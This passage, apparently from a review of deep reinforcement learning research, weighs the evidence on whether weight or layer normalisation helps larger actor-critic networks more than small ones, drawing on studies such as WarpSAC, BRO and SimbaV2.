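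The study contains one direct test of normalisation at two critic sizes. On two tasks, removing the rescaling that keeps the weight vectors at length 1 substantially reduced the small critic's return but changed the large critic's much less. This is the opposite of what the claim predicts, although the test concerned normalisation of weights rather than features, and included only critics with low-rank corrections.

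### When data are plentiful

In *WarpSAC*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also tested weight normalisation at two network sizes. They started from FlashSAC, a version of soft actor-critic for large-scale robot simulation that rescales the columns of its weight matrices after every update. They switched this rescaling on and off in networks with one and two residual blocks. The agents had abundant data because many copies of the simulation ran in parallel.

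In the smaller network, switching the rescaling off markedly improved performance on two of the four robot tasks. In the larger network the difference was smaller, and the version without rescaling did as well or better on all four. The effect of rescaling therefore rose from clearly negative to roughly zero as the network grew, which does not support the claim that large networks need normalisation.

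Wu and colleagues suggest that the constraint leaves a small network too little freedom to fit its targets. Rescaling prevents growing weights from lowering the effective learning rate, which could also matter.

The results differed when each agent had only ordinary amounts of data. The version with rescaling had the best final return on three of four tasks, and the version without it was slightly better on the fourth. Experiments in this setting also compared several network sizes, but all of them used rescaling. At each size, they varied only sample weight decay, which draws recent experience more often. In a network with one block, sample weight decay raised the return on a humanoid running task from 210 to 467. Its advantage shrank in larger networks on the easier tasks, so some remedies help small networks most.

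These experiments make data variety a serious rival explanation for successful scaling. An agent that sees many different states and actions has fewer unseen actions in its targets, so it has less need for a constraint on their values. But a constraint can still help when data are abundant. With 4,096 parallel simulations, Zhuang's low-rank correction raised the average return of a 70-million-weight critic on walking tasks from 32.5 to 35.6.

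### Losses, shortcuts and gradients

Scaled Q-learning directly compared a classification loss with L2 normalisation. The classification loss helped the larger network more than the smaller one, while the gains from normalisation showed no such trend. But scaling does not require a classification loss. BRO used quantiles instead, and simply adding classification losses made its training unstable.

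Shortcut connections alone do not explain success either, because Bjorck's large network had them and failed. Their arrangement may still matter, since Dong and colleagues list networks with multiple shortcuts, from *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), among the approaches that help larger networks. Such designs and spectral normalisation both aim to control gradients in deep networks, so several remedies may address the same underlying problem of gradient size.

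The deepest successful agents avoid bootstrapping. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) found that greater depth in both the actor and the critic improved contrastive learning. A contrastive critic learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states that did not, so its targets come from the data instead of its own predictions. The success of these agents suggests that depth is less of an obstacle when the targets do not depend on the network.

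### How strong is the interaction?

Normalisation matters much more in larger networks when a large unnormalised critic becomes unstable and a small one does not, because it then determines whether the large network learns. Bjorck's five tasks are the best example, because the small network had too little room to improve to gain as much from normalisation as the large one. BRO also supports this, as do the results from Bu's group, whose critics often diverged at a width of 2,048 units but not at ordinary width, although the batch size differed too.

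There is little evidence that adding normalisation to an already stable critic helps more as the critic grows. Scaled Q-learning, whose networks were already normalised in other ways, is one example. SimbaV2's stricter normalisation helped more in larger networks on HumanoidBench but not on the DeepMind Control tasks. The two direct tests of normalising the weights, both from 2026, found larger effects in the smaller network, but the effect was harmful in one test and helpful in the other.

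Small networks can also depend completely on normalisation, especially with narrow data or many updates. Size is therefore one of several conditions that can make bootstrapping unstable, and probably not the most important. A better test would be to train BroNet at every size with and without layer normalisation, keeping the shortcut connections in both versions and tuning the learning rate for each.
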